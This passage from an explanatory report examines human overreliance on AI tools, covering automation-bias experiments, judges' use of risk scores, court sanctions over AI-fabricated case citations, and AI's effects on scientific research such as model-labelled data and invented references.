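Using the assistant also made people more confident in their answers. In Shaw and Nave's first study, participants with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those working alone. Their accuracy was only five points higher, at roughly 51%, because the assistant was right on about half of the puzzles. Both groups were overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 points for people with the assistant and about 20 for those without it.

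Participants who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third study, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and their ratings were about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong. Still, a rating 10 points higher was associated with 22% higher odds of a right answer. Lawyers therefore have reason to act when a memo seems wrong to them, but a lack of doubt is only weak evidence that the memo is sound.

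Users also overestimate a tool's accuracy because they count the errors they miss as correct answers, and the less they check, the more they overestimate it. User A in the earlier example accepted 95 of 100 answers and rejected five. She would conclude that the tool is right 95% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.

An AI tool's good record on easy tasks can mislead even a user who catches every error. Suppose 90% of a lawyer's requests are easy, such as summarising a letter, and the tool gets 2% of them wrong. The other 10% are hard, such as finding authority on an unsettled point, and the tool gets 30% of those wrong.

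- The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, so the tool is right more than 95% of the time.
- The hard requests account for 3 of those 4.8 points, or more than 60% of all errors.

A lawyer who is 95% confident in every answer from an AI tool trusts it about the right amount on average, but far too much on the requests that matter most. This mistake is easier to make because the same chat window handles both those requests and the ones the tool answers more reliably. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that general-purpose models can create an illusion of universal competence, which hides their weaknesses in particular fields.

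It is less certain how strongly an AI tool's success on easy tasks affects how carefully professionals check its work on hard ones. Shaw and Nave's participants solved puzzles of a single type, and Steyvers and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions throughout. Neither study shows whether a long run of sound summaries makes someone careless in checking the next research memo.

### Deadlines and second readers

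Shaw and Nave's second study only partly supports the idea that people rely more on AI tools under time pressure, which could explain a bad late-night filing. In the study, 228 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and another 257 had as long as they liked. Everyone could use the assistant on all but one puzzle, which served as the baseline.

| | Without the assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
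|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |

The two right-hand columns cover only people who opened the chat at least twice, so they show a bigger effect than the earlier table. These users lost eight or nine points under the time limit, whether the assistant was right or wrong. Participants did not consult the assistant more often under the time limit (50% of puzzles, compared with 54% without it), and they followed its wrong advice about as often (72% and 75%).

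Time pressure made people less able to replace a bad answer. Across the three studies, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in about 18% of cases under normal conditions, but only 6% under time pressure. The share who rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong rose from about 6% to 14%. A lawyer who distrusts a paragraph late at night has the same problem, because deleting it leaves a gap in the brief.

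A 30-second countdown is a crude approximation of a filing deadline. Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered puzzle as wrong, whereas a lawyer can ask for an extension, drop a weak argument or spend the remaining hours on the riskiest citations. The experiment also shows why people under pressure want the tool. When the assistant was right, frequent users with 30 seconds did much better than people with unlimited time and no assistant, though the frequent users were self-selected.

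Law firms and research groups usually have a second reader to catch errors the first one missed. If a junior lawyer and a partner each catch 70% of errors, and they miss errors independently, only 9% get past both. But each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. If each then catches only 40%, together they miss 36%, more than the 30% that one careful reader would miss.

Suppose a careful reader catches a share *c* of errors and each of two relaxed readers catches a share *r*. Together, the relaxed readers miss more errors than the careful reader when (1 − *r*)² is greater than 1 − *c*. If *c* is 70%, this happens when *r* is below about 45%. The formula assumes that the relaxed readers miss errors independently, which overstates how many they catch together, because the same plausible sentence may fool both of them.

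These catch rates are illustrative rather than measured. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments worked alone, so the experiments did not measure how much people relax when someone else will read the work. People who use an AI tool may also assume that the tool or its publisher has checked the work. A partner may assume that the junior lawyer opened the cases, while the junior lawyer assumes there was no need because the publisher advertises hallucination-free links.

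### Judges who override risk scores

Professionals do not defer to every automated recommendation. Courts in the United States have used statistical risk scores for years to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or face another arrest. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on how these scores affect judges' decisions and found no sign of overreliance.

A randomised field trial covering 1,891 cases tested the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk from nine factors. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes in predicting reoffending as judges in the control group. Neither overly harsh nor overly lenient errors differed significantly between the groups.

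The 70% figure cannot show that judges deferred to the score, because a judge who never looked at it would still agree with it in many cases. To measure deference, the figure would have to be compared with how often judges without the score made the decision it would have recommended. The null result on errors doesn't rule out an effect either. If the trial split its cases evenly, a difference in an outcome that occurs 30% of the time would have to be about four percentage points to be statistically significant. The scores could also have improved some decisions and worsened others, leaving the totals unchanged.

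Other studies in the review also suggest limited influence. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that its effect shrank over time, the opposite of what growing automation bias would produce. In a laboratory experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

Judges are sometimes right to override a score. Across six pretrial tools, AUC values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, so the scores were informative but far from conclusive. One study of the Public Safety Assessment found that following the tool's recommendations would have led to more errors than judges made unaided. Judges can also use facts that the formula leaves out, such as remorse, though not all judges use them well. A study of 62 judges found that some beat the algorithm with this extra information.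 Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not try to find every relevant study, and almost all the research is American. Their conclusion also concerns a narrow kind of tool, because the scores in the review mostly come from simple statistical formulas. None of the judges was reading a finished opinion written by a language model.

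### Why a draft may be harder to reject than a score

A judge has to form a view of the defendant with or without a risk score, so the judge can easily see when the score conflicts with that view. Ignoring the score adds no work. Rejecting a draft brief takes more work, because someone then has to write another one. In the earlier formula, *R*, the loss from redoing an answer, is close to zero for a score and may be several hours for a brief.

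People reading an AI tool's draft may also have no view of their own to compare it with. A lawyer who asks a tool for the leading case on an unfamiliar question doesn't know which case it is, and she hasn't read the cases the tool cites. By contrast, a judge who consults a risk formula at a bail hearing has information that the formula lacks.

The laboratory results fit this account. Grgić-Hlača's participants had already made a prediction when they saw the algorithm's advice, and they rarely changed it. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle, and most who did so adopted its answer. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Grgić-Hlača's 7% covers all cases, probably including many where the advice matched the participant's own prediction, and because predicting a future arrest is a different task from solving a puzzle.

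Professional experience does not seem to protect judges from accepting wrong answers. Gultekin-Várkonyi recounts that in July 2025 Judge Julien Xavier Neals of the federal court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotations and cited a case that apparently did not exist. The withdrawn opinion shows that such errors can get through a judge's chambers as well as a law firm, but not how often they do.

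The contrast has other possible explanations. Risk scores do not come with several paragraphs of confident reasoning, and years of public argument over them may have made judges wary. The scores are also only moderately accurate, so judges have good reason to consider other evidence. The labour-saving explanation seems the most useful for legal work, because it predicts that someone who is sceptical of a score can still be careless in checking a draft. It remains an inference, since the studies of scores differ from the studies of chat assistants in almost every other respect.

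A direct test would give lawyers drafts with and without planted errors, and have half of the lawyers write down their own answer before seeing the draft. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised medical trial that uses part of this design. The trial compares doctors exposed to deliberately wrong model advice with doctors exposed to error-free advice. All of them have had training in AI, and using the model is voluntary. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists ChatGPT-4o as the assistant.

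This comparison isolates the effect of the errors because both groups have the same tool. It has no group without AI, so it can't show whether a tool that is sometimes wrong is worse than no tool. The *Trust or Verify?* protocol lists an enrolment of 50. With 25 doctors in each group and one overall score per doctor, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. A version for lawyers would need many more participants to detect a modest effect, and even more to test whether writing down an answer first reduces it.

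## Why did invented case law keep reaching the courts after lawyers had been warned?

In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them poor access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more bogus citations.

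Castel fined the lawyers partly for this response. He found they had acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and making misleading statements to the court. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls *Mata* the first high-profile case of a lawyer using hallucinated authority in a brief, though a Brazilian court had already fined a lawyer in April 2023 over a submission co-written with ChatGPT. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalled expecting in 2023 that the story would spread widely enough to "inoculate" many lawyers against similar mistakes, an assumption he now called naive. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports more than 2,000 decisions worldwide since *Mata* that involve AI-fabricated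 material.

Wider use of AI tools probably explains much of that growth. Court records also show that lawyers did things that felt like checking, such as asking a second person or the model itself to review a draft, but nobody opened the cited cases.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, maintains the database. He includes a decision if the court did more than mention AI in passing and explicitly or implicitly found that one side had used hallucinated material. He leaves out cases where this was only alleged, though he makes exceptions for some judicial decisions.

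MPR News (2025) reported a total of 206 in July 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 that December. The database's own page listed 1,455 cases in May 2026, and The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,600 from 35 countries in June. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, found 2,184 in October. Williams cites the highest published figure, "over 2293".

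| Date | Total entries | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 206 | |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.9 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The total kept rising through 2026, but the pace stopped increasing. Charlotin described the same change in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, and put the rate at 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. Five entries a day would be about 455 a quarter, and the difference is probably due to older decisions that he added late.

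A case appears in Charlotin's database only if an opponent or judge notices the error, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin finds the decision or hears about it from someone else. The database therefore omits errors that lawyers catch before filing and errors that nobody notices. Charlotin told NPR, in an article that MPR News published, that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had recorded.

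The errors in the database are also easier to detect than the ones outside it. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 documented errors and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Misrepresentations are harder to spot than invented cases, so they probably make up more than 26% of the errors that lawyers file.

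### Why the count is not an error rate

The number of recorded cases is the product of four quantities: how many documents people file, what share of them AI helped to write, what share of those contain hallucinated material, and what share of the faulty ones lead to a recorded decision. Only the third reflects how careful users are, and the database doesn't measure it.

Williams reports that in a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints, text flagged by a detector as AI-generated rose from roughly 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. If AI use in all court filings also grew eighteenfold while the share of AI-assisted filings that were faulty halved, there would still be nine times as many faulty filings. The database could therefore keep growing even if lawyers became more careful.

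The sample is only a rough guide to AI use in briefs, where most invented cases appear. A complaint, which opens a lawsuit by setting out facts and claims, usually cites much less case law than a brief. If the detector also wrongly flags about 1% of human writing, the real starting point in 2023 was close to zero and the growth was much more than eighteenfold. The figure is good evidence that AI use in filings has risen a lot, but dividing the number of recorded cases by it would not give an error rate.

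### Who files invented cases, and with which tools

Most American entries involve litigants who represent themselves. Vaquill AI counted 885 such entries out of 1,492 (59%), and 587 involving lawyers (39%). Many of these litigants have nobody else to ask. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems.

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 accounts posted on Reddit by people without legal training who had acted on AI-generated legal guidance. A minority described comparing several models or asking an online community before they acted. Most accounts didn't mention any checking, though some writers may have checked and left it out.

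In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, 65 were solo practices and 51 had between two and 25 lawyers, so about 90% were small. She notes that small and solo practices dominate the profession, so this share alone doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless than those at big firms. Lawyers at small firms may also have less access to costly research databases and fewer colleagues to read a draft. The sample also included two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

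It is harder to say which tools are responsible. In Vaquill AI's count, only 117 of the 587 entries involving lawyers name a tool. About 57 of those mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT could top the list because more people use it. The Straits Times reports that the data suggest specialised legal tools are more reliable than mainstream chatbots, but the counts can't support that conclusion without figures for how many filings lawyers prepare with each kind of tool.

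Some users may not realize they are using an AI tool. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior English prosecutor who cited an imaginary case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an ordinary internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". In October 2026 the barrister Matthew Lee recorded the hundredth suspected or confirmed British case of AI hallucination in his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

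### When AI review replaces reading

The defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, said he found cases through an internet search and then ran his brief through three rounds of AI review. National Law Review (2026) reports that 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. He had never checked the citations himself, though he admitted that he could use legal research tools through a bar library.

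The three rounds of review seem to have done little to catch invented cases. If each round had removed half of the invented cases still in the draft, the 14 that remained would imply about 112 at the start, in a brief that ended up with 60 cases in total. The AI review may even have added some of the fake ones. Only a search for the cases in a legal database would have settled whether they existed.

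The lawyer then filed two more documents citing invented legal authority, including his response to the court's order to explain the original citations. Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and, in February 2026, entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on its defence. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had uncovered the fake citations.

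The Straits Times reports that a Louisiana lawyer wrote a motion with Claude, and a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. Even after this warning, the lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the new version without reviewing it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

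The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer doubt every quotation, since a draft with several known errors probably contains others. He seems to have just corrected the errors the clerk found. The corrected draft probably looked more trustworthy to him than the first, although nobody had checked either against the court decisions.

### When colleagues and policies fail

In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case, several partners reviewed a brief and none caught the false authority in it. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* reports that a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to draft part of the brief. She told the court she knew other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review.

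Here, two readers each left the check to someone else. A partner reading for strategy and style can review every page without noticing an invented case. Review by several partners is therefore little evidence that a brief's citations are sound, unless one of them was specifically assigned to open the cases.

The firm's investigation also fell short. Its lead lawyer argued that only one of 58 citations was false. The opposing lawyers then found 14 places where a cited case did not support the point, some with made-up quotations or holdings. They also found hallucinations in two earlier filings. In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the drafting partner $10,000. The judge said the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to discover and disclose all the errors.

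The drafting partner and others at the firm, which had about 440 attorneys, had published articles warning lawyers to verify AI output. She said she knew that AI tools could hallucinate but had not understood that they could invent case law. Her claim is hard to accept at face value, since another court had already sanctioned her for at least twelve invalid citations produced with AI, and a lawyer facing a penalty has a strong incentive to claim a misunderstanding.

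Still, a warning may work for one kind of error and not for another. Scientific American describes an experiment in which Boston University researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses before they used it. Students warned that it misrepresents academic sources checked its summaries more often, but a warning about complex mathematics had no significant effect on how often students checked its maths answers. Some participants already trusted ChatGPT's mathematics, and some said the time limit gave them less opportunity to check.

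A written firm policy didn't prevent the errors in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which lawyers on both sides filed invented citations in a Mississippi federal court. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the city's Texas lawyer used an AI research tool that her firm had built for itself. She disregarded the firm's policy on using it, and the tool was not designed for Mississippi law. She argued that the legal propositions were correct even though the cases were fictitious. Judge Sharion Aycock called this irrelevant to the lawyer's failure to check the citations.

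Each side also had a local Mississippi lawyer who shared responsibility for the filings under the court's rules. Neither local lawyer checked what their out-of-state colleague had written. Aycock found that the local lawyers were careless but did not act in bad faith, and she warned against acting as a "rubberstamp". In June 2026 she removed all four lawyers from the case, fined them $8,000 in total and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from the district for two years.

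These cases show how checks fail but not how often, because firms whose policies work don't have to explain them to a judge, and many lawyers who skip checks probably file sound briefs by luck. The accounts also come largely from people trying to reduce a penalty. The least disputed fact is that nobody on the filing side checked the faulty citations against the original decisions before filing.

### Judges' own orders

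Judges have also issued orders with invented material, as the withdrawn opinion in New Jersey showed. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools and universities. His order named plaintiffs who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify it, and he replaced it within days. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) notes that the replacement still cited a 1974 decision that apparently did not exist.

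Wingate later told Senator Chuck Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant". According to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026), both he and the New Jersey judge said that the faulty decisions had skipped their chambers' usual review. The skipped review explains how the first Mississippi order got out, but not why an invented case remained in the replacement, which the court issued after lawyers had pointed out serious errors.

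In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out a later injunction in the case and sent the dispute to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that Wingate's court had called the errors "clerical" and said they did not affect its reasoning. The appeals judges disagreed, and National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) shows they objected that Wingate had deleted the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. They also found serious legal errors, so AI use was only part of the reason for the decision.

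Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who admitted using ChatGPT for research and issuing an order with two fictitious citations. Faulty orders can do more damage than faulty briefs because people have to obey orders. But the losing side has a strong reason to read an order closely, as Mississippi's lawyers did.

### How large the penalties have become

In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge said the usual sanction for AI-generated fake cases was between $1,500 and $5,000, according to Bloomberg Government. Later payments have sometimes been much larger, partly because opposing lawyers now ask for the cost of exposing the errors. In Vaquill AI's count, the largest payment in an American case involving a lawyer was $110,204.38. But only 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers included a payment of more than a dollar, and the median was $3,000.

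Published totals for one prominent penalty are wrong. In March 2026 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations across three appeals. A different article on Mondaq gives a combined total of $116,315.09, based on a fine of $45,000 for each lawyer. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) and Exterro, a legal software company, both list the fine as $15,000 each, which Exterro says covers all three appeals.

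The larger figure apparently comes from multiplying $15,000 by three. That counts the three appeals twice, since the court chose $15,000 partly because the misconduct affected three cases, according to a State Bar of Michigan summary. The lawyers must also pay their opponents' legal fees, which Mondaq puts at $26,315.09, and double the opponents' costs, which were apparently zero. The correct total is 2 × $15,000 + $26,315.09 = $56,315.09. On these figures, the sanction was slightly smaller than the one in Illinois three months earlier, although Mondaq calls it probably the largest yet for AI-hallucinated briefs.

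*Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn.* is also weaker evidence about AI than some coverage suggests, because the court never expressly found that AI had produced the citations, as LawNext points out. Judge John Bush (2026) wrote that the court had ordered the lawyers to say whether they used generative AI and how they checked their citations. They refused to answer and claimed that the order was void, partly because a clerk had signed it. Bush held that lawyers must personally read and verify every case they cite, however the citations were produced.

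### Do sanctions make lawyers check?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions keep lawyers checking AI-generated briefs. In Cao's model, inspecting a piece of work is worthwhile when *g* × Δ*q* ≥ *c*, where *g* is how reliably inspection separates good work from bad, Δ*q* is how much is at stake in telling them apart, and *c* is the cost of inspection. Fines, malpractice claims and damage to a lawyer's reputation raise Δ*q*, so checking remains worthwhile even when *c* is high. Cao concludes that attorneys now check these briefs before filing, but cites no data on how many do.

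The fines alone are probably too small to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose that confirming that 40 cited cases exist takes three minutes per case, or two hours in total. At $575 an hour, the rate Judge Failla accepted in *Flycatcher*, the check takes $1,150 of a lawyer's time. With a typical payment of $3,000, skipping the check would cost more on average than doing it only if skipping led to a payment at least 38% of the time. With a payment of $110,000, the threshold falls to about 1%. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

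Losing a client or the right to practise is a much bigger threat than a $3,000 fine, so Cao's argument could still hold for lawyers who weigh the risk. But the Louisiana lawyer thought Claude had fixed his quotations, and a lawyer who believes a draft is accurate expects no penalty, however large the fine. Sanctions would then work mainly by convincing lawyers that their own drafts might be wrong.

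Some lawyers repeat the mistake even after a court has warned them. Scientific American reports that an Alabama lawyer promised not to cite another invented case, then cited one in the next sentence of his filing. The Louisiana lawyer who represented the plaintiff in *Withers* kept citing non-existent cases after the court raised the problem, and a bankruptcy court sanctioned her two months after her hearing. In Pfefferkorn's sample, five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days.

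Penalties and warnings don't stop everyone, since some lawyers reoffended. The number of repeat offenders doesn't show how many lawyers were deterred, because those who became more careful wouldn't appear in the database again. Some of the repeated filings may also predate the first sanction. Five repeat offenders among more than 100 cases is a small number, but Pfefferkorn's data end in October 2025, and other lawyers in the data may have reoffended since.

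Neither the rising total nor the levelling off in 2026 shows whether sanctions worked. If AI use kept growing while the number of new cases stayed flat, the share of AI-assisted filings that were faulty may have fallen. Better tools could have caused that without any change in lawyers' habits. Judges may also have become less willing to write about each fake citation. Record-keeping could have slipped too, since Charlotin told Bloomberg Government in December 2025 that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

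Comparing lawyers with self-represented litigants removes some of these problems, because changes in record-keeping probably affect both groups. Only lawyers risk suspension and damage to a professional reputation. If those risks had made lawyers much more careful, their share of new cases should have fallen. In the data Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025, lawyers accounted for about 42% of the American cases involving either group. Subtracting her numbers from Vaquill AI's gives a share of about 39% for cases added over the following year.

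That small drop could be due to chance or to differences in how the two counts classified people. The comparison also assumes that AI use grew at the same rate in both groups. If it grew faster among lawyers, their checking could have improved even though their share stayed nearly constant. The result gives little support to the idea that professional penalties greatly reduced errors, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

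Better reporting of sanctions would help only a little. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) summarises a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require courts to report AI-related sanctions to a central office. The resulting list would be more complete than the crowd-sourced one it replaced, but nobody would know how many faulty filings went unnoticed. Payments to lawyers who expose fake citations, like the one in *Flycatcher*, could discourage careless filing but also bring more cases to light, so the count might rise even as deterrence improved.

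Researchers could test directly whether sanctions reduce invented citations by taking random samples of briefs from court records before and after a widely reported sanction. They would check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained, and compare the change with that in courts where no such sanction had occurred. If one brief in 200 contains an invented case, they would need about 9,400 briefs from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall by half. Software can search for that many citations, although people would have to confirm the apparent fakes. Repeating the check on briefs by lawyers in the sanctioned lawyer's city would show whether a penalty has more effect on those likely to have heard about it.

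## What has reliance on AI done to research?

Lawyers read their opponents' briefs closely because finding an error can help them win. Few people have such a strong reason to check a scientific paper. AI tools can affect every stage of a paper, from the choice of topic to the peer review. The clearest evidence is of invented references, because anyone can check whether a cited work exists. It is much harder to tell whether AI has changed what scientists choose to study.

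### Which topics scientists choose

The largest study of this question is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify 310,957 papers (0.75%) as using AI methods, based on titles and abstracts, and its classifications agreed well with experts' labels. Common methods included support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which are much older than chat assistants. This approach would usually miss a scientist who used ChatGPT only to polish the prose, because abstracts seldom mention that.

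Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it first led a project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 years for those who did not.

These gaps may partly reflect who adopts AI. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI. Someone with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of at least one AI paper, and someone with 100 papers would have a 53% chance. If one such paper is enough to count as an AI user, prolific scientists will be overrepresented among the users even if AI does nothing for their output. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, and AI users still had an advantage. But a scientist in a richer laboratory might adopt AI sooner and publish more for other reasons, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't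 fully establish cause.

One study measured the range of topics by turning each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. It compared batches of papers that used AI with batches of papers that didn't, measuring the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper.

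The study's abstract describes its first result by saying that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) likewise says that the range of topics under investigation shrinks. Both descriptions suggest a change over time, but the 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers. If scientists added AI papers on popular subjects and kept writing everything else, the AI papers would cover a narrower range of topics, but science as a whole would lose none unless AI papers replaced work on other subjects.

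Shared vocabulary might also explain some of the difference, since two abstracts that both mention neural networks may appear more similar than their subjects are. Hao and colleagues prefer the explanation that AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. A topic's earlier impact and funding priority were almost unrelated to how much AI research it attracted.

An AI tool that supplies missing data could broaden research. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. Early drug development showed no such shift. The study covers only one tool, but comparing changes in two groups of proteins gives better evidence of cause than comparing AI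 papers with other papers.

After AlphaFold's release, biologists kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate. They seem to have used its predictions to help with experiments, which is some evidence that they did not rely on it too much.

### Labels that change a study's conclusion

Letting a language model produce the data can make a paper wrong. Social scientists often need to sort thousands of texts, for example by marking each sentence in a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing. Research assistants used to do this by hand, but a model can do it far faster.

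Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often the switch changes a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks for which human labels already existed, and had 18 models redo the labelling with at least five versions of the prompt. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with both sets of labels. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted the model-based conclusion as wrong in three situations:

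- It showed a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none.
- It missed a significant difference that the human labels showed.
- It found a significant difference in the opposite direction.

The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These averages give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Someone who ignored the data, declared "no difference" half the time and otherwise picked a direction at random would be wrong for 50% of the hypotheses with no difference and 75% of the others, an average of 62.5%. The smallest models were therefore not much better than guessing.

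A model can label most texts correctly and still produce a false finding if its error rates differ between the groups being compared. Suppose 40% of the sentences in both the Labour and Conservative manifestos are right-wing, and the model misses a tenth of them. It also wrongly labels 5% of Labour's other sentences as right-wing, and 15% of the Conservatives'. The model would then label 39% of Labour's sentences and 45% of the Conservatives' as right-wing. With 1,000 sentences from each party, that difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01), although the true shares are equal and 90% of the labels are right.

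Labelling more sentences would only make this false result look more certain. This fits the study's finding that 100 human labels protected better against false positives than 100,000 model labels. Researchers can correct for model errors statistically, but the corrections Baumann and colleagues tested made real differences easier to miss.

The risk of a wrong conclusion depended more on the task than on the model or the prompt. It ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models classifying political ideology. Prompt choices explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, so careful wording does little to prevent wrong conclusions.

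Trying many prompts and models until one gives a pleasing result can produce false positives. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A high figure is unsurprising, since 18 models and five prompts make 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. The figure still matters because a researcher who adjusts the prompt until the results "look right" may be doing the same kind of search without intending to deceive.

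The 31% figure probably includes some trivial disagreements. If the human labels give p = 0.04 and the model's give p = 0.06, the study counts a wrong conclusion, though the results hardly differ. Error rates approached 70% for results near the usual threshold of 0.05. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues removed texts that human labellers disagreed on, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones. Today's rate may be lower, because newer models have replaced those they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and better models carried less risk in the study.

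Researchers often get little encouragement to check the labels that language models produce. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers that tested language models for labeling data or gave guidance on using them. Of the 85 that recommended using the models, 48 ignored validation. The review covers the advice researchers receive rather than what they do, but many people probably learn the method from these papers.

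### Tests that a model passes too easily

A good test score can also mislead a researcher. Researchers measure how well a predictive model works by training it on some of their data and testing it on the rest. Data leakage occurs when the training includes information that the model should not have. For example, if scans from the same patient appear in both sets, the model may recognise the patient instead of the disease. It then does well in the published test but badly in a new hospital.

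In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. Their list later grew to about 650 papers in 30 fields. Like the database of court cases, it is a count of reported errors, not an error rate. Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined studies that claimed machine learning could predict civil wars better than older statistical methods, and found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors.

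Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science* that without clear protocols to catch errors, AI could do science more harm than good. Leakage supports their case well because it is hard to detect from the outside. The software works as designed, and a reader of the paper sees only an impressive score.

### Invented references

Invented references usually do less damage than bad labels or leakage because they often leave a paper's results untouched. They are also much easier to count. The best-known audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. His team used AI to check papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one in 2,828 papers from 2023 had a fabricated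 reference, compared with one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026.

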